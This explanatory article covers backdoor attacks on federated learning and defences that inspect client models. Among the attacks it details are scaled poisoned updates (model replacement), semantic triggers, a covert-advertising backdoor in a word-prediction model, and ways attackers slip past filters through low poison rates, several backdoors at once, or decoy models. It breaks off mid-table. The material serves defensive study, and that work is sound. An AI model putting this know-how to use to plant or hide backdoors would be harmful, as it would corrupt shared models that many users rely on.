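# Detecting backdoored client models in federated learning from their activations and outputs

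## How does a backdoor enter a model trained by many clients?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or household devices. Each client trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which merges the results it receives. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Google, named the method and proposed it for tasks such as next-word prediction on a phone keyboard, where the training data is everything a person types, including passwords.

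The server sees neither the clients' data nor their training. An attacker who controls a client can therefore train its copy of the model to behave normally except on inputs the attacker chooses, then submit it with the others. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. One family of defences runs every submitted model on some input before the server merges them, compares each model's output scores or activations (the numbers its internal layers produce) with those of the others, and drops the models that look suspicious. How well this can work depends on how the server merges the models and what the attacker submits.

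### One round of training

At the start of round $t$ the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current global model $G^t$. Client $i$ trains it for a few passes over its own data and returns the resulting local model $L_i^t$. The difference $L_i^t - G^t$ is the client's update, a list with one number for each weight in the network. The server averages the $n$ updates and adds the average to the old global model:

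$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L_i^t - G^t\right)$$

The original version of federated averaging, by McMahan and colleagues, gives more weight to clients with more training examples. Much of the work on backdoors instead weights all clients equally. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, explains that a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

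In a toy example, ten clients train a network with two weights, currently 0.50 and 0.10. The first weight serves the ordinary task, and the second matters only for the attacker's purpose. Nine honest clients send the update (0.03, 0.00). The attacker controls the tenth client and sends (0.03, 0.40), aiming to raise the second weight to 0.50. The mean update is (0.03, 0.04), so the new global model is (0.53, 0.14). The poisoned update has moved the second weight only a tenth of the way to the attacker's target.

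In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) found that averaging cancels most of a naively poisoned model's contribution and that the global model soon forgets the rest. They overcome this by scaling up the update before submitting it, a method they call model replacement. Under the rule above, the attacker multiplies the update by $n$, here ten, and sends (0.30, 4.00). The mean becomes (0.057, 0.40), which brings the second weight to exactly 0.50. The method works best late in training, when the honest updates roughly cancel one another and so interfere little with the scaled one. In a real network the backdoor is spread over many weights (the image classifier in their experiments has 2.7 million), and the same arithmetic applies to each.

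### What the attacker wants

Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, a defence that has clients check one another's models, write the attacker's goal as a condition on the merged model. Let $f(x, G)$ be the output of model $G$ on input $x$, let $I$ be the set of inputs that contain the trigger, and let $T$ be the label the attacker has chosen. If $G$ is the merged model that the round would have produced without the attack and $G_*$ the one it produces with it, the attacker wants

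$$f(x, G_*) = \begin{cases} T & \text{if } x \in I \\ f(x, G) & \text{if } x \notin I \end{cases}$$

The condition in the second line makes a backdoor hard to find, but it constrains only the final output. Methods that inspect activations rely on the assumption that a backdoor changes the activations in earlier layers, even on inputs without the trigger.

The trigger can be almost anything. In *BadNets* (2017), a single bright pixel in the bottom-right corner of an image of a handwritten digit makes the network misclassify it as a different digit. The attacker has to add this pixel to each image when using the backdoor. A semantic trigger is a feature of the scene itself. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a classifier to label cars as birds when the wall behind them had vertical stripes, so anyone's unaltered photograph of such a scene sets off the backdoor. More recent attacks add realistic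 features to training images. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), for example, uses an image-editing model to make a person appear to wear black sunglasses.

Text models can be backdoored in the same way. *DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), another defence, uses the example of a word-prediction model that completes "pasta from astoria tastes" with "delicious", so a user who types an ordinary sentence gets a covert advertisement. Experimenters also use label swaps, in which the attacker relabels every example of one class. The whole class then acts as the trigger, so measuring accuracy for each class should expose the attack.

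Four quantities describe an attack and its effect. Main-task accuracy (MA) is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Backdoor accuracy (BA), which some papers call attack success rate, is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label:

$$\text{BA} = \frac{|\{x \in I : f(x, G_*) = T\}|}{|I|}$$

A clean model can have a backdoor accuracy (BA) above zero because it sometimes gives the attacker's label by mistake. The poisoned-model rate (PMR) is the share of a round's submitted models that are poisoned, and the poisoned-data rate (PDR) is the share of a malicious client's training data used to train the backdoor. The default experiment in *CrowdGuard* has a PMR of 45%, with nine malicious clients out of twenty, and a PDR of 10%. With a higher PDR, the local model learns the backdoor more thoroughly but also differs more from the honest models.

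An attacker who only wants to wreck the model cannot stay hidden for long, because anyone with a test set can measure the damage. A backdoor barely changes accuracy on that test set. In the word-prediction experiment of *DeepSight*, an attack on an undefended system reached a BA of 100% while MA fell from 22.6% to 22.4%. (MA is low in both cases because the model has to pick the next word from a dictionary of 50,000.) On images, *CrowdGuard* reports a BA of 80% and a fall in MA from 62.0% to 61.5%. A drop of half a percentage point would not raise an alarm in a system that changes every round.

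A backdoor can leave test accuracy almost unchanged, largely because its trigger is rare. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found only twelve pictures of cars in front of striped walls in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. In a test set with the same proportion of these pictures, misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by 0.02 percentage points.

### Clients whose data differ

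So far the nine honest clients in the example have agreed perfectly, which real clients never do. If training examples are assigned to clients uniformly at random, every client holds a small sample of the same distribution, and the data are IID (independent and identically distributed). McMahan and colleagues call every other case non-IID and regard it as normal in federated learning, since the data on one person's phone do not represent the population.

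A few datasets divide naturally among clients. *BackFed* includes handwriting split by writer, with 3,550 clients, and Reddit posts split by user, with 83,293 clients. Most detection experiments instead split a benchmark such as CIFAR-10 artificially.

One way to make clients' data non-IID is to give each client a main label. The experimenter fills a fixed share of the client's dataset with examples of that label and draws the rest evenly from all labels. As the share rises from zero to one, the data go from IID to a single class per client. A variant gives each client two main labels. In the most extreme case, no two clients share a label. In one *CrowdGuard* test, each of ten clients, four of them malicious, held a different one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The paper's description of the datasets makes $q = 1$ the disjoint case, but it lists the disjoint experiment under $q = 0.0$, so readers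 have to rely on the verbal description instead of the number.

The other common method draws each client's label shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to one. A concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls the skew. As $\alpha$ grows without bound, all clients get the same mix, and as it approaches zero, each client gets one class. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) used this method to split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients. The runs had no attacker, but plain averaging still lost accuracy as the clients' label mixes diverged, falling to 30.1% in the most skewed settings.

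The same value of $\alpha$ can describe different amounts of skew in different papers. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by the overall share of each class, which is 0.1 when ten classes are equally common. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full $\alpha$ and treats 0.5 as severe skew. With ten equally common classes, 0.5 under the second convention gives the same distribution as 5 under the first. Papers also choose different values. Dao and colleagues list backdoor papers that use 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9.

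This matters for detection because the most obvious filter is an outlier test, which rejects updates that lie far from the majority. In the toy network, an honest client that photographs only trucks would move the weights by (0.05, 0.38). Its update would lie 0.38 from the nine typical updates, while the unscaled poisoned update lies 0.40 from them. A cut-off of 0.1 would reject both, and a cut-off of 0.5 would admit both. A cut-off of 0.39 would separate them, but only someone who already knew which update was poisoned could choose it. If the clients' labels are fully disjoint, the problem is worse because there is no typical update to measure from.

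Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that because federated learning is designed to benefit from diverse data, the server should accept models that diverge from the global one, and an attacker can hide among them. *DeepSight* agrees and warns that if a server rejects unusual clients, the resulting model will work poorly for them. It instead looks for signs of what each model was trained on.

### Removing updates or weakening them

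Defences fall into two broad groups, filtering and influence reduction. Filtering means trying to identify the poisoned models and leave them out of the average. Influence reduction keeps every model, or does not separate poisoned models from clean ones, and limits how much any one model can affect the combined model.

Clipping is the standard example of influence reduction. The server sets a maximum length $S$ and shrinks any longer update to fit, multiplying it by

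$$\lambda_i = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert L_i^t - G^t \rVert}\right)$$

where the double bars denote the update's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The direction stays the same. *DeepSight* sets $S$ to the median length of the round's updates. In the toy example that median is 0.03, and the scaled poisoned update (0.30, 4.00) has a length of about 4.01. Clipping reduces it to roughly (0.002, 0.030), and the second weight ends the round at 0.103 where the attacker wanted 0.50.

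Clipping works well against scaling but much less well against an attacker who controls several clients and uses a simple backdoor. In tests on a network-intrusion detector, *DeepSight* found that clipping alone left BA at 87.5%, compared with 100% with no defence, when the backdoor covered a single phase of a Mirai botnet attack. The server can also add random noise to weaken any remaining backdoor, but this lowers accuracy. In the *CrowdGuard* comparison, a noise-based defence cut MA from 62.0% to 50.6% and left BA at 80%.

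Filtering avoids this loss when it works, and it shows the server which clients to exclude in future. But it requires someone to inspect the individual models, which secure aggregation prevents. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic technique that protects clients' privacy by revealing only the combined update. Defenses from the two groups can also be combined, as in *DeepSight*, which filters first and then clips the updates that remain.

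Both kinds of defence usually assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Without an honest majority, a median length could fall outside the honest range, and a filter that sorts models into two clusters and discards the smaller one would discard the honest models. *CrowdGuard* requires an honest majority both in the whole population and among the clients in each round. A majority in the population does not guarantee one in every round. If 450 of 1,000 clients are malicious and the server draws 20 at random, malicious clients will outnumber honest ones in about one round in four. Many attackers control a much smaller share of clients, and *BackFed* assumes 10%.

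### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter's verdict on a model is "positive" if it flags the model as poisoned. A true positive (TP) is then a poisoned model that the filter flags, and a false positive (FP) a benign model that it flags by mistake. A true negative (TN) is a benign model that it accepts, and a false negative (FN) a poisoned one that gets through. Four rates follow:

| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
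|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | share of poisoned models that the filter flags |
| True-negative rate (TNR) | TN / (TN + FP) | share of benign models that it accepts |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged models that are poisoned |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | share of accepted models that are benign |

The *DeepSight* comparison shows why one rate is not enough to judge a defence. In the word-prediction test, FLGuard, an earlier defence with an outlier-based filter, had an NPV of 100%, so no poisoned model got past it, but its precision was only 20.4%. With 10 malicious clients among the 100 in a round, that precision is consistent with the server discarding 49 models, 39 of them from honest clients. The TPR is then 100%, but the TNR is only 57%.

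Precision and NPV also depend on how many attackers there are, while TPR and TNR by definition do not. A filter that catches every poisoned model and wrongly flags 5% of the benign ones has a precision of 94% at a PMR of 45%. At a PMR of 1%, its precision falls to 17%, because it flags about five benign models for every poisoned one. In a round with no attackers, TPR is undefined and every flag is a mistake, so TNR is the only useful figure.

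## Why would a hidden backdoor show on inputs without the trigger?

A server that tests submitted models does not know the trigger, and a careful attacker leaves the predictions unchanged on inputs without it. The server therefore has to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones that make the same predictions. The idea of using activations to do this comes from work on an easier problem, in which the defender has the poisoned training data but does not know which examples are poisoned.

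### Finding poisoned examples inside one model

Suppose a company trains a traffic-sign classifier on images from an untrusted supplier, who has added stop signs with stickers on them and labelled them as speed limits. The trained network classifies both the real speed-limit signs and the doctored stop signs as "speed limit", but it detects the features of a speed-limit sign in the former and the features of a stop sign plus a sticker in the latter. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, used this difference to separate doctored images from real ones.

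Activation clustering starts by training the network on the untrusted data and recording the last hidden layer's activations for every training example. Then, for one label at a time, it compresses each example's activations to ten numbers and splits the examples into two clusters. The algorithm always produces two clusters, even when no example is poisoned, so the defender still has to judge whether either one is poisoned. The most reliable test in these experiments was to retrain the network without one of the clusters and then use the new network to classify the removed examples. If it classifies most of the removed "speed limits" as stop signs, the cluster was poisoned.

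In a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 10% of each class was poisoned. The clusters correctly separated poisoned from clean for 99.97% of examples, compared with only 58.6% when the raw pixels were clustered instead. The trigger was a small pattern in the corner of the image, and it became easy to find only after the network had learned to rely on it.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each example a score instead. Let $R(x_i)$ be the activations of example $i$ in a late layer, $\bar{R}$ their mean over all examples with the same label, and $v$ the direction in which they vary most. The outlier score is

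$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains. This works if the poisoned examples differ from the clean ones in a common direction, and by enough for that direction to dominate the variation. Tran and colleagues prove a sufficient condition. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned, the two groups have means $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$, and neither group's variance exceeds $\sigma^2$ in any direction, the score separates them almost completely when

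$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

With 5% poisoned examples, the means have to lie about 11 standard deviations apart, and with 10%, about 7.7.

In tests on CIFAR-10, the attacker added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 real images of one label. One pass of removal usually left ten or fewer poisoned images. In the worst of the main results, it left 57 of 250. Even then, BA fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, close to the 1.2% of a clean network. Like clustering, the method failed on raw pixels. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes the method for models trained on source code.

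The separation can fail even when triggered examples are available. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined backdoors in networks that nobody had attacked and found that activation clustering could not distinguish sets containing triggered images from clean sets. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) describes attacks that deliberately suppress the separation using only poisoned data, although a smaller difference remained.

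### From many examples to many models

Both of the 2018 methods compare a single model's activations on different examples, some of which contain the trigger. The poisoned examples stand out because the network responds to the trigger. A federated server instead compares many models on the same example, which does not contain the trigger, so it cannot observe this response. The 2018 results show that a backdoor changes activations when the trigger is present, but not whether it also changes them when the trigger is absent.

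The attacker is also stronger in federated learning. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) distinguishes attackers who partly control the training from those who have full control because they do the training themselves. Chen and colleagues and Tran and colleagues assume that the defender trains the model, whereas a malicious client fully controls its own local model and can change the training objective or edit the weights by hand.

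If the points in the separation condition stand for models instead of examples, the share $\varepsilon$ is the PMR, and at a PMR of 45% the required distance falls to about 3.7 standard deviations. But $\sigma$ then includes the differences between honest models, which grow when clients hold different data. There are also far fewer models than examples. The finite-sample version of the result needs more samples as the number of activations grows, and a round with 20 models has far too few for a layer with hundreds of activations.

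Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, stay closer to the original methods. Each client runs its own data through one shared model, averages the activations of its examples with the suspected target label, and sends the average to the server, which looks for outliers. A malicious client's average includes its triggered examples if the client computes it honestly. Wang and colleagues assume that it does, and suggest that trusted hardware could enforce this. A defender who inspects the submitted models instead doesn't need that assumption, but has no triggered examples.

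Their experiments also show that a trace has to reveal nearly every poisoned update. With 3% malicious clients and 12,000 rounds of training on handwritten characters, backdoor accuracy eventually approached 100% under every existing defence they tested, including a refinement of spectral signatures, because each defence let a few poisoned updates through and their effects accumulated.

### Does training towards a label raise its score everywhere?

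One argument for a trace on ordinary inputs starts from the output layer. Let $h(x)$ be the penultimate-layer activations for input $x$. The score of the attacker's label $T$ is $w_T \cdot h(x) + b_T$, where $w_T$ is a list of weights and $b_T$ a constant, and the network turns the scores into probabilities. With the usual training objective (cross-entropy), one step on a triggered example $x$ labelled $T$ adds $\eta(1-p_T)\,h(x)$ to the weights and $\eta(1-p_T)$ to the constant. Here $p_T$ is the probability that the model currently gives $T$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For any other input $x'$, the change in the output layer raises the score of $T$ by

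$$\eta\,(1-p_T)\left(1 + h(x)\cdot h(x')\right)$$

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so their activations are never negative. This makes the expression positive for every $x'$, and the step therefore raises the score of $T$ on ordinary inputs too.

Further training can undo this. The malicious client also trains on ordinary examples, and each one not labelled $T$ pushes the score of $T$ back down. Once the pushes on $b_T$ cancel out, the average probability of $T$ over the training data equals the share of examples labelled $T$. Suppose the client's clean data cover ten labels evenly and the PDR is 10%. Then 19% of the examples are labelled $T$, with 9% from the clean data and 10% from the triggered examples. A model that has learned both tasks perfectly gives $T$ a probability of one on the triggered examples and an average of 10% on the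 clean ones, the same as a clean model would.

Federated clients usually stop after a few passes over their data, so some of the shift probably survives. This evidence is ambiguous, however, because an honest client with 19% of its images under label $T$ would also raise the score. *DeepSight* (Rieger et al.) looks for signs of this kind.

### Must the hidden layers change?

In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger and colleagues argue that an attacker may be able to keep the final prediction on ordinary inputs unchanged, but cannot avoid changing the behaviour of at least some neurons in the deeper layers.

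A backdoor almost has to show on triggered inputs, since a new output requires different activations or different output weights, but it need not show on ordinary inputs. For example, a neuron could output $\max(0, s - 0.9)$, where $s$ is the brightness of one corner pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. If that pixel never exceeds 0.9 in an ordinary image, the neuron outputs zero on all of them, and none would reveal the backdoor. In a triggered image with $s = 1$, the neuron outputs 0.1, and a large weight in the next layer can turn this into a decisive score for $T$. An attacker who found an unused neuron could build this by hand.

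Such a clean design is less likely in federated learning for two reasons. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts weights that many inputs share, so a backdoor trained this way tends to affect inputs without the trigger too. If an attacker edits the weights instead, the averaging step still dilutes the neuron, as it does any other unscaled update.

The experiments in *CrowdGuard* support the argument as a general tendency. Its filter, which examines every layer on ordinary inputs, caught every poisoned model in almost every setting. In the first round of training from random weights, however, it accepted all the models, including the poisoned ones, although the rates in the paper's results table would mean that it rejected them all. Every model changes a great deal in that round, which may hide the backdoor's effect, and the attack also failed. Even in later rounds, the plain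 distance between a local model's activations and the global model's did not clearly identify the poisoned models, and the trace emerged only after further processing.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that some backdoors do escape detection. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key, which allows it to alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. (Efficient means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.)

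One proof shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any model from testers who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The attacker adds a component to the network that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and, if it does, takes over the output. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original disagree. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. It does not cover testers who read the weights, who might notice the component.

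A stronger result covers testers who have all the weights and the training data, and can therefore compute every activation. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for two kinds of neural network, both with a single hidden layer of random weights. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The other assumes that it is hard to find a fully connected group hidden in a random network of points. Under these assumptions, no efficient test, including spectral signatures, can detect the backdoor in these two kinds of neural network.

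Neither result fits federated training well. A client starts from the weights the server sends, so it does not choose the random numbers that hide the stronger backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call that construction a proof of concept because most networks are then trained by gradient descent, and they leave open whether the backdoor could survive that training. They show that the signature backdoor can survive it, but a client cannot add components to a network whose structure the server has fixed. The client would have to build the signature check from existing neurons, and averaging with honest models would probably break the check. Unlike the bank, the server can also compare the client's model with the starting model and other clients' models.

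The theorems therefore do not show that a malicious client can hide a backdoor from the server. But if the cryptographic assumptions hold, nobody can prove that every backdoor in every network leaves a trace an efficient test can find. Goldwasser and colleagues expect backdoors planted through poisoned data to be detectable in many cases, citing spectral signatures. In federated learning, the evidence for a visible trace comes from experiments with particular attacks.

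### Which inputs to test on

If a backdoor changes activations on ordinary inputs, some inputs will show the change better than others. For the backdoor that turns cars in front of striped walls into birds, a picture of a car on a road probably activates many of the affected neurons, a picture of a frog fewer, and random noise perhaps none. The defender does not know which inputs resemble the trigger, so it is useful to test a varied set.

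*CrowdGuard* (Rieger et al.) considers three sources of inputs for testing client models: random inputs, test data held by the server, and the clients' own data. It argues that models do not make meaningful predictions on random inputs, and that a server cannot realistically be expected to hold suitable test data. Sending clients' data to the server would defeat the purpose of federated learning, so *CrowdGuard* sends the models to the clients instead. A fourth option is to generate inputs, either with a separate model that produces realistic images or by adjusting an image until a submitted model gives some label a high score.

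| Test inputs | What they can reveal | Cost | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | General shifts in label scores; may miss changes that only realistic inputs activate | Very low | Needs no real data, but the server must inspect individual models |
| Dataset held by the server | Scores and activations on realistic inputs, for the labels that the dataset covers | Someone must collect data that resemble the clients' | Exposes no client's test data, but the server must inspect individual models |
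| Clients' private data | Behaviour on the real task, including unusual inputs that few clients have | Clients must receive and run many models, and malicious ones can report false verdicts | Data stay with their owners, but the models can leak information about other clients' data |
| Generated inputs | Behaviour on approximations of real inputs; perhaps something close to the trigger | Training a generator, or a separate search for each model and label | Inputs derived from a client's model may resemble its private data |

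*CrowdGuard* has clients test one another's models in secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that the computer's owner cannot read, to limit leakage. A client took an average of 29.5 seconds to check 20 models inside an enclave and 18.1 seconds on an ordinary processor without one.

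## What can the output layer reveal without any real data?

A server without test data can still inspect how each client changed the network's weights and run the submitted models on random inputs. *DeepSight*, by Rieger and colleagues, uses these two sources to build a filter that tries to infer which labels each client trained on, rather than searching for the trigger. These labels can help identify an attacker, who has to fill much of the training data with one label to create a strong backdoor, while most honest clients have more varied data.

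### How training labels mark the output layer

The output layer has one neuron for each label, and every training example moves all of them. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, derive how far. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the model gives label $j$, and let $y_j$ be 1 for the example's own label and 0 for all others. The error at neuron $j$ is $p_j - y_j$, and one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the neuron's constant $b_j$ and its weights $w_j$ by

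$$\Delta b_j = -\eta\,(p_j - y_j), \qquad \Delta w_j = -\eta\,(p_j - y_j)\,h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ stands for the penultimate-layer activations.

An untrained network with four labels might give each label a probability of 0.25. An example of label 1 then produces errors of −0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, so the training step raises the score for label 1 three times as much as it lowers the score for each other label. Over a whole dataset, the output neurons of frequent labels tend to change the most.

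In a network that has already learned the main task, ordinary examples produce errors close to zero and so change the output layer little. A triggered example produces a large error because the attacker has relabelled an input that the network classifies correctly and with confidence. If the input is a car and the attacker labels it "bird", the error is close to +1 at the car neuron and −1 at the bird neuron. A modest number of triggered examples can therefore change the output layer more than many ordinary ones.

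### Measuring how one-sided an update is

Rieger and colleagues start by adding up the changes to each output neuron. For client $i$ with local model $L_i$, global model $G$ and label $j$, the update energy is

$$E_{i,j} = \left|b_j(L_i) - b_j(G)\right| + \sum_{r}\left|w_{j,r}(L_i) - w_{j,r}(G)\right|$$

where $w_{j,r}$ is the weight that connects neuron $j$ to neuron $r$ of the penultimate layer. The Normalized Update Energy, or NEUP, is the neuron's squared share of the total over all $P$ labels:

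$$C_{i,j} = \frac{E_{i,j}^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{P} E_{i,k}^2}$$

The division makes clients comparable. An attacker who multiplies the whole update by $\lambda$, as in model replacement, also multiplies every energy by $|\lambda|$, but the division cancels this factor.

The next step counts how many labels played a substantial part in the update. This count is the number of Threshold Exceedings:

$$\text{TE}_i = \left|\left\{\,j : C_{i,j} > \max\left(0.01, \tfrac{1}{P}\right)\cdot \max_k C_{i,k}\right\}\right|$$

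The shares use squared energies, so the condition is easier to understand by comparing the energies themselves. A neuron counts if its energy is more than 50% of the largest with four labels, about 32% with ten, and 10% with 100 or more. The server labels a model as suspicious if its count is below half the median for that round.

Here are three clients of a four-label network:

| Client | Update energies | Shares (NEUPs) | A label counts above | Exceedings |
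|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, one dominant label | 8, 1, 1, 1 | 0.955, 0.015, 0.015, 0.015 | 0.239 | 1 |
| Honest, all four labels | 3, 3, 2, 3 | 0.290, 0.290, 0.129, 0.290 | 0.073 | 4 |
| Honest, only label 1 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.750, 0.083, 0.083, 0.083 | 0.188 | 1 |

If most clients in the round hold all four labels, the median is four exceedances and the cut-off is two. The attacker's model has only one, so it counts as suspicious. So does the model of the honest client with a single label, whose energies follow from the errors of −0.75 and 0.25 above. The measure detects one-sided training data, and a backdoor is only one possible reason for such data.

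The attacker's energies in the table are more extreme than plain gradient descent can produce. The errors $p_j - y_j$ sum to zero over the labels, so whatever one neuron gains the others lose, and no neuron's energy can exceed the total of the rest. With four labels and three equal small energies, the largest energy can be at most three times each of the others. A real backdoor may also move two neurons strongly, as in the car and bird example, which would give a count of two. The paper is ambiguous about counts equal to the cut-off, because its text calls a model poisoned if the count is below the cut-off, but its pseudocode also includes equal counts. With a cut-off of two, this model would pass under the text's rule and be flagged as poisoned under the pseudocode's.

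The 1% factor is a compromise between missing poisoned models and flagging honest ones. Rieger and colleagues varied it on their network-intrusion detector, with 70 honest and 30 poisoned models. At lower values, more of the small energies in poisoned models counted, so the classifier missed more of these models. At higher values, it began to flag honest models. Above 5%, the honest models' counts fell so far that the cut-off fell too, and the TPR dropped again.

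### Grouping similar clients before deciding

The server groups the models whose clients seem to have had similar training data and then makes one decision for each group, so a suspicious label alone does not remove a model. The server compares the models in three ways.

The simplest comparison between two clients is the angle between their changes to the output-layer constants. If $u$ and $v$ are the two lists of changes, their cosine distance is $1 - u\cdot v/(\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$. Scaling either list by a positive factor doesn't change this distance. Clients can also be compared by their NEUPs, which should be similar when their label mixes are similar.

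For the last comparison the server runs the models. It generates $M = 20{,}000$ random inputs $s_m$ and computes a Division Difference, or DDif, for every label:

$$\text{DDif}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{f_j(s_m, L_i)}{f_j(s_m, G)}$$

Here $f_j$ is the probability that a model gives label $j$. The local and global models receive the same random noise, so the ratio of the local probability to the global one shows what the client's training has changed, even though a prediction on noise means nothing in itself. If the global model gives "bird" a probability of 0.10 on some input and the local model gives it 0.14, the ratio is 1.4. A ratio above one on most inputs suggests that the client trained heavily on birds. A single input can distort the average, because a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.010 gives a ratio of ten. The server repeats the calculation with three different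 sets of random inputs.

The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then groups the models separately by each measure. It finds dense groups of points and determines the number of clusters automatically. The older algorithm k-means needs this number in advance, which an attacker can exploit. If the number is set to two, a few malicious clients can submit random models that fill one cluster, so the remaining poisoned models are grouped with the honest ones in the other.

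This gives five clusterings: one by cosine distance, one by NEUP and three by DDif. For each of them the server sets the distance between two models to 0 if they share a cluster and to 1 if they do not, and it merges the results into

$$d = \frac{1}{3}\left(d_{\text{cos}} + d_{\text{NEUP}} + \frac{d_{\text{DDif},1} + d_{\text{DDif},2} + d_{\text{DDif},3}}{3}\right)$$

The merged distance between two models is 1/9 if only one of the DDif clusterings separates them, and 1/3 if only the cosine-distance clustering does. HDBSCAN runs again on these merged distances to produce the final clusters.

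The server removes a whole cluster if at least one third of its models are suspicious, and otherwise keeps every model in it. In a cluster of nine with two suspicious models, for example, all nine stay. Rieger and colleagues set the limit below one half because their classifier is more likely to miss a poisoned model than to flag an honest one.

This vote corrects isolated errors. If the classifier flags one honest model in a cluster of ten similar ones, the other nine outvote the flag. The vote helps less when an honest client's data has only one label. If that client is alone in its cluster, no other model can outvote its flag, and if the others in its cluster hold the same single label, the classifier will probably flag them all. The client can be cleared only if its cluster includes clients with more varied data.

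The server clips and averages the models that remain. In the last round of training it also averages each cluster separately, including the rejected ones, and sends every client the result for its own cluster. If the clustering has separated attackers from honest clients, a backdoor that survived until then stays with the attackers.

Running the models takes most of the time. Filtering and averaging 100 word-prediction models with 20 million weights each took 6.0 minutes, and computing the DDifs took 5.7 of those minutes. These calculations are independent, so a server could do them in parallel.

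### The attacker's dilemma

A filter that looks for one-sided labels will miss a backdoor that makes up only a small part of the training data. Rieger and colleagues accept this because they think such a backdoor is too weak to matter, and averaging with the honest models dilutes it further. An attacker can train a stronger backdoor by raising the poisoned data rate (PDR), but that makes the model conspicuous, and the filter removes it.

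The attacker could try to compensate by scaling up the weak update, so the design includes clipping. If the server clips every update to length $S$ and averages them all, the attackers together can move the global model by at most $\text{PMR}\times S$ in one round. At a PMR of 25%, that is a quarter of the length of a typical update.

Word prediction shows most clearly how a high poisoned data rate (PDR) makes an attacker easier for the filter to detect. An honest user's posts spread over much of the 50,000-word dictionary, but at a PDR of 50%, half of the attacker's training labels come from the five words of "pasta from astoria tastes delicious".

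The dilemma holds only if every backdoor weak enough to pass the filter is also weak enough for clipping and averaging to suppress. The paper supports this with experiments, not a theorem. It proves only that scaling leaves the cosine distances, the NEUPs and the Threshold Exceedings unchanged.

### Where filtering alone fails

In its main tests on text and network traffic, the filter made no mistakes, but those tests used strong backdoors, with a PDR of 50% for network traffic. Rieger and colleagues then varied the PDR from 5% to 100% on the intrusion detector, with 25 poisoned models in a round. At 5% the filter recognised none of the poisoned models. At both 8% and 10% it missed 6 of the 25, a TPR of 76%. It flagged no honest model at any PDR. BA was 0% throughout because clipping neutralised the poisoned models that the filter accepted.

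At 5%, both the clustering and the classifier failed. At 8% and 10% the clustering had put some poisoned models together with honest ones, and the classifier did not flag them either. A separate experiment measured how many poisoned models each component caught by itself at a PDR of 10%, for three kinds of household device:

| TPR at a PDR of 10% | Weather station | Smart plug | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
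| Clustering by cosine distance | 100% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Clustering by DDif | 63.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Clustering by NEUP | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Threshold Exceedings classifier | 60.0% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Complete filter | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These results support combining several measures, since the cosine distances and the DDifs each failed on devices where the other succeeded. However, the complete filter has a TPR of 100% here, which is hard to reconcile with the 6 missed models at the same PDR. The percentages in the table fit 30 attackers rather than 25, so the two experiments may have used different settings.

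A low PDR is one way to make the training labels look varied. Another is to teach the model several backdoors at once. In the intrusion detector the attacker can do this by including more phases of the Mirai botnet's activity among the traffic that the model should accept as harmless. Rieger and colleagues ran this attack for ten rounds at a PDR of 65% and averaged the BA over nine types of device:

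| Phases in the backdoor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
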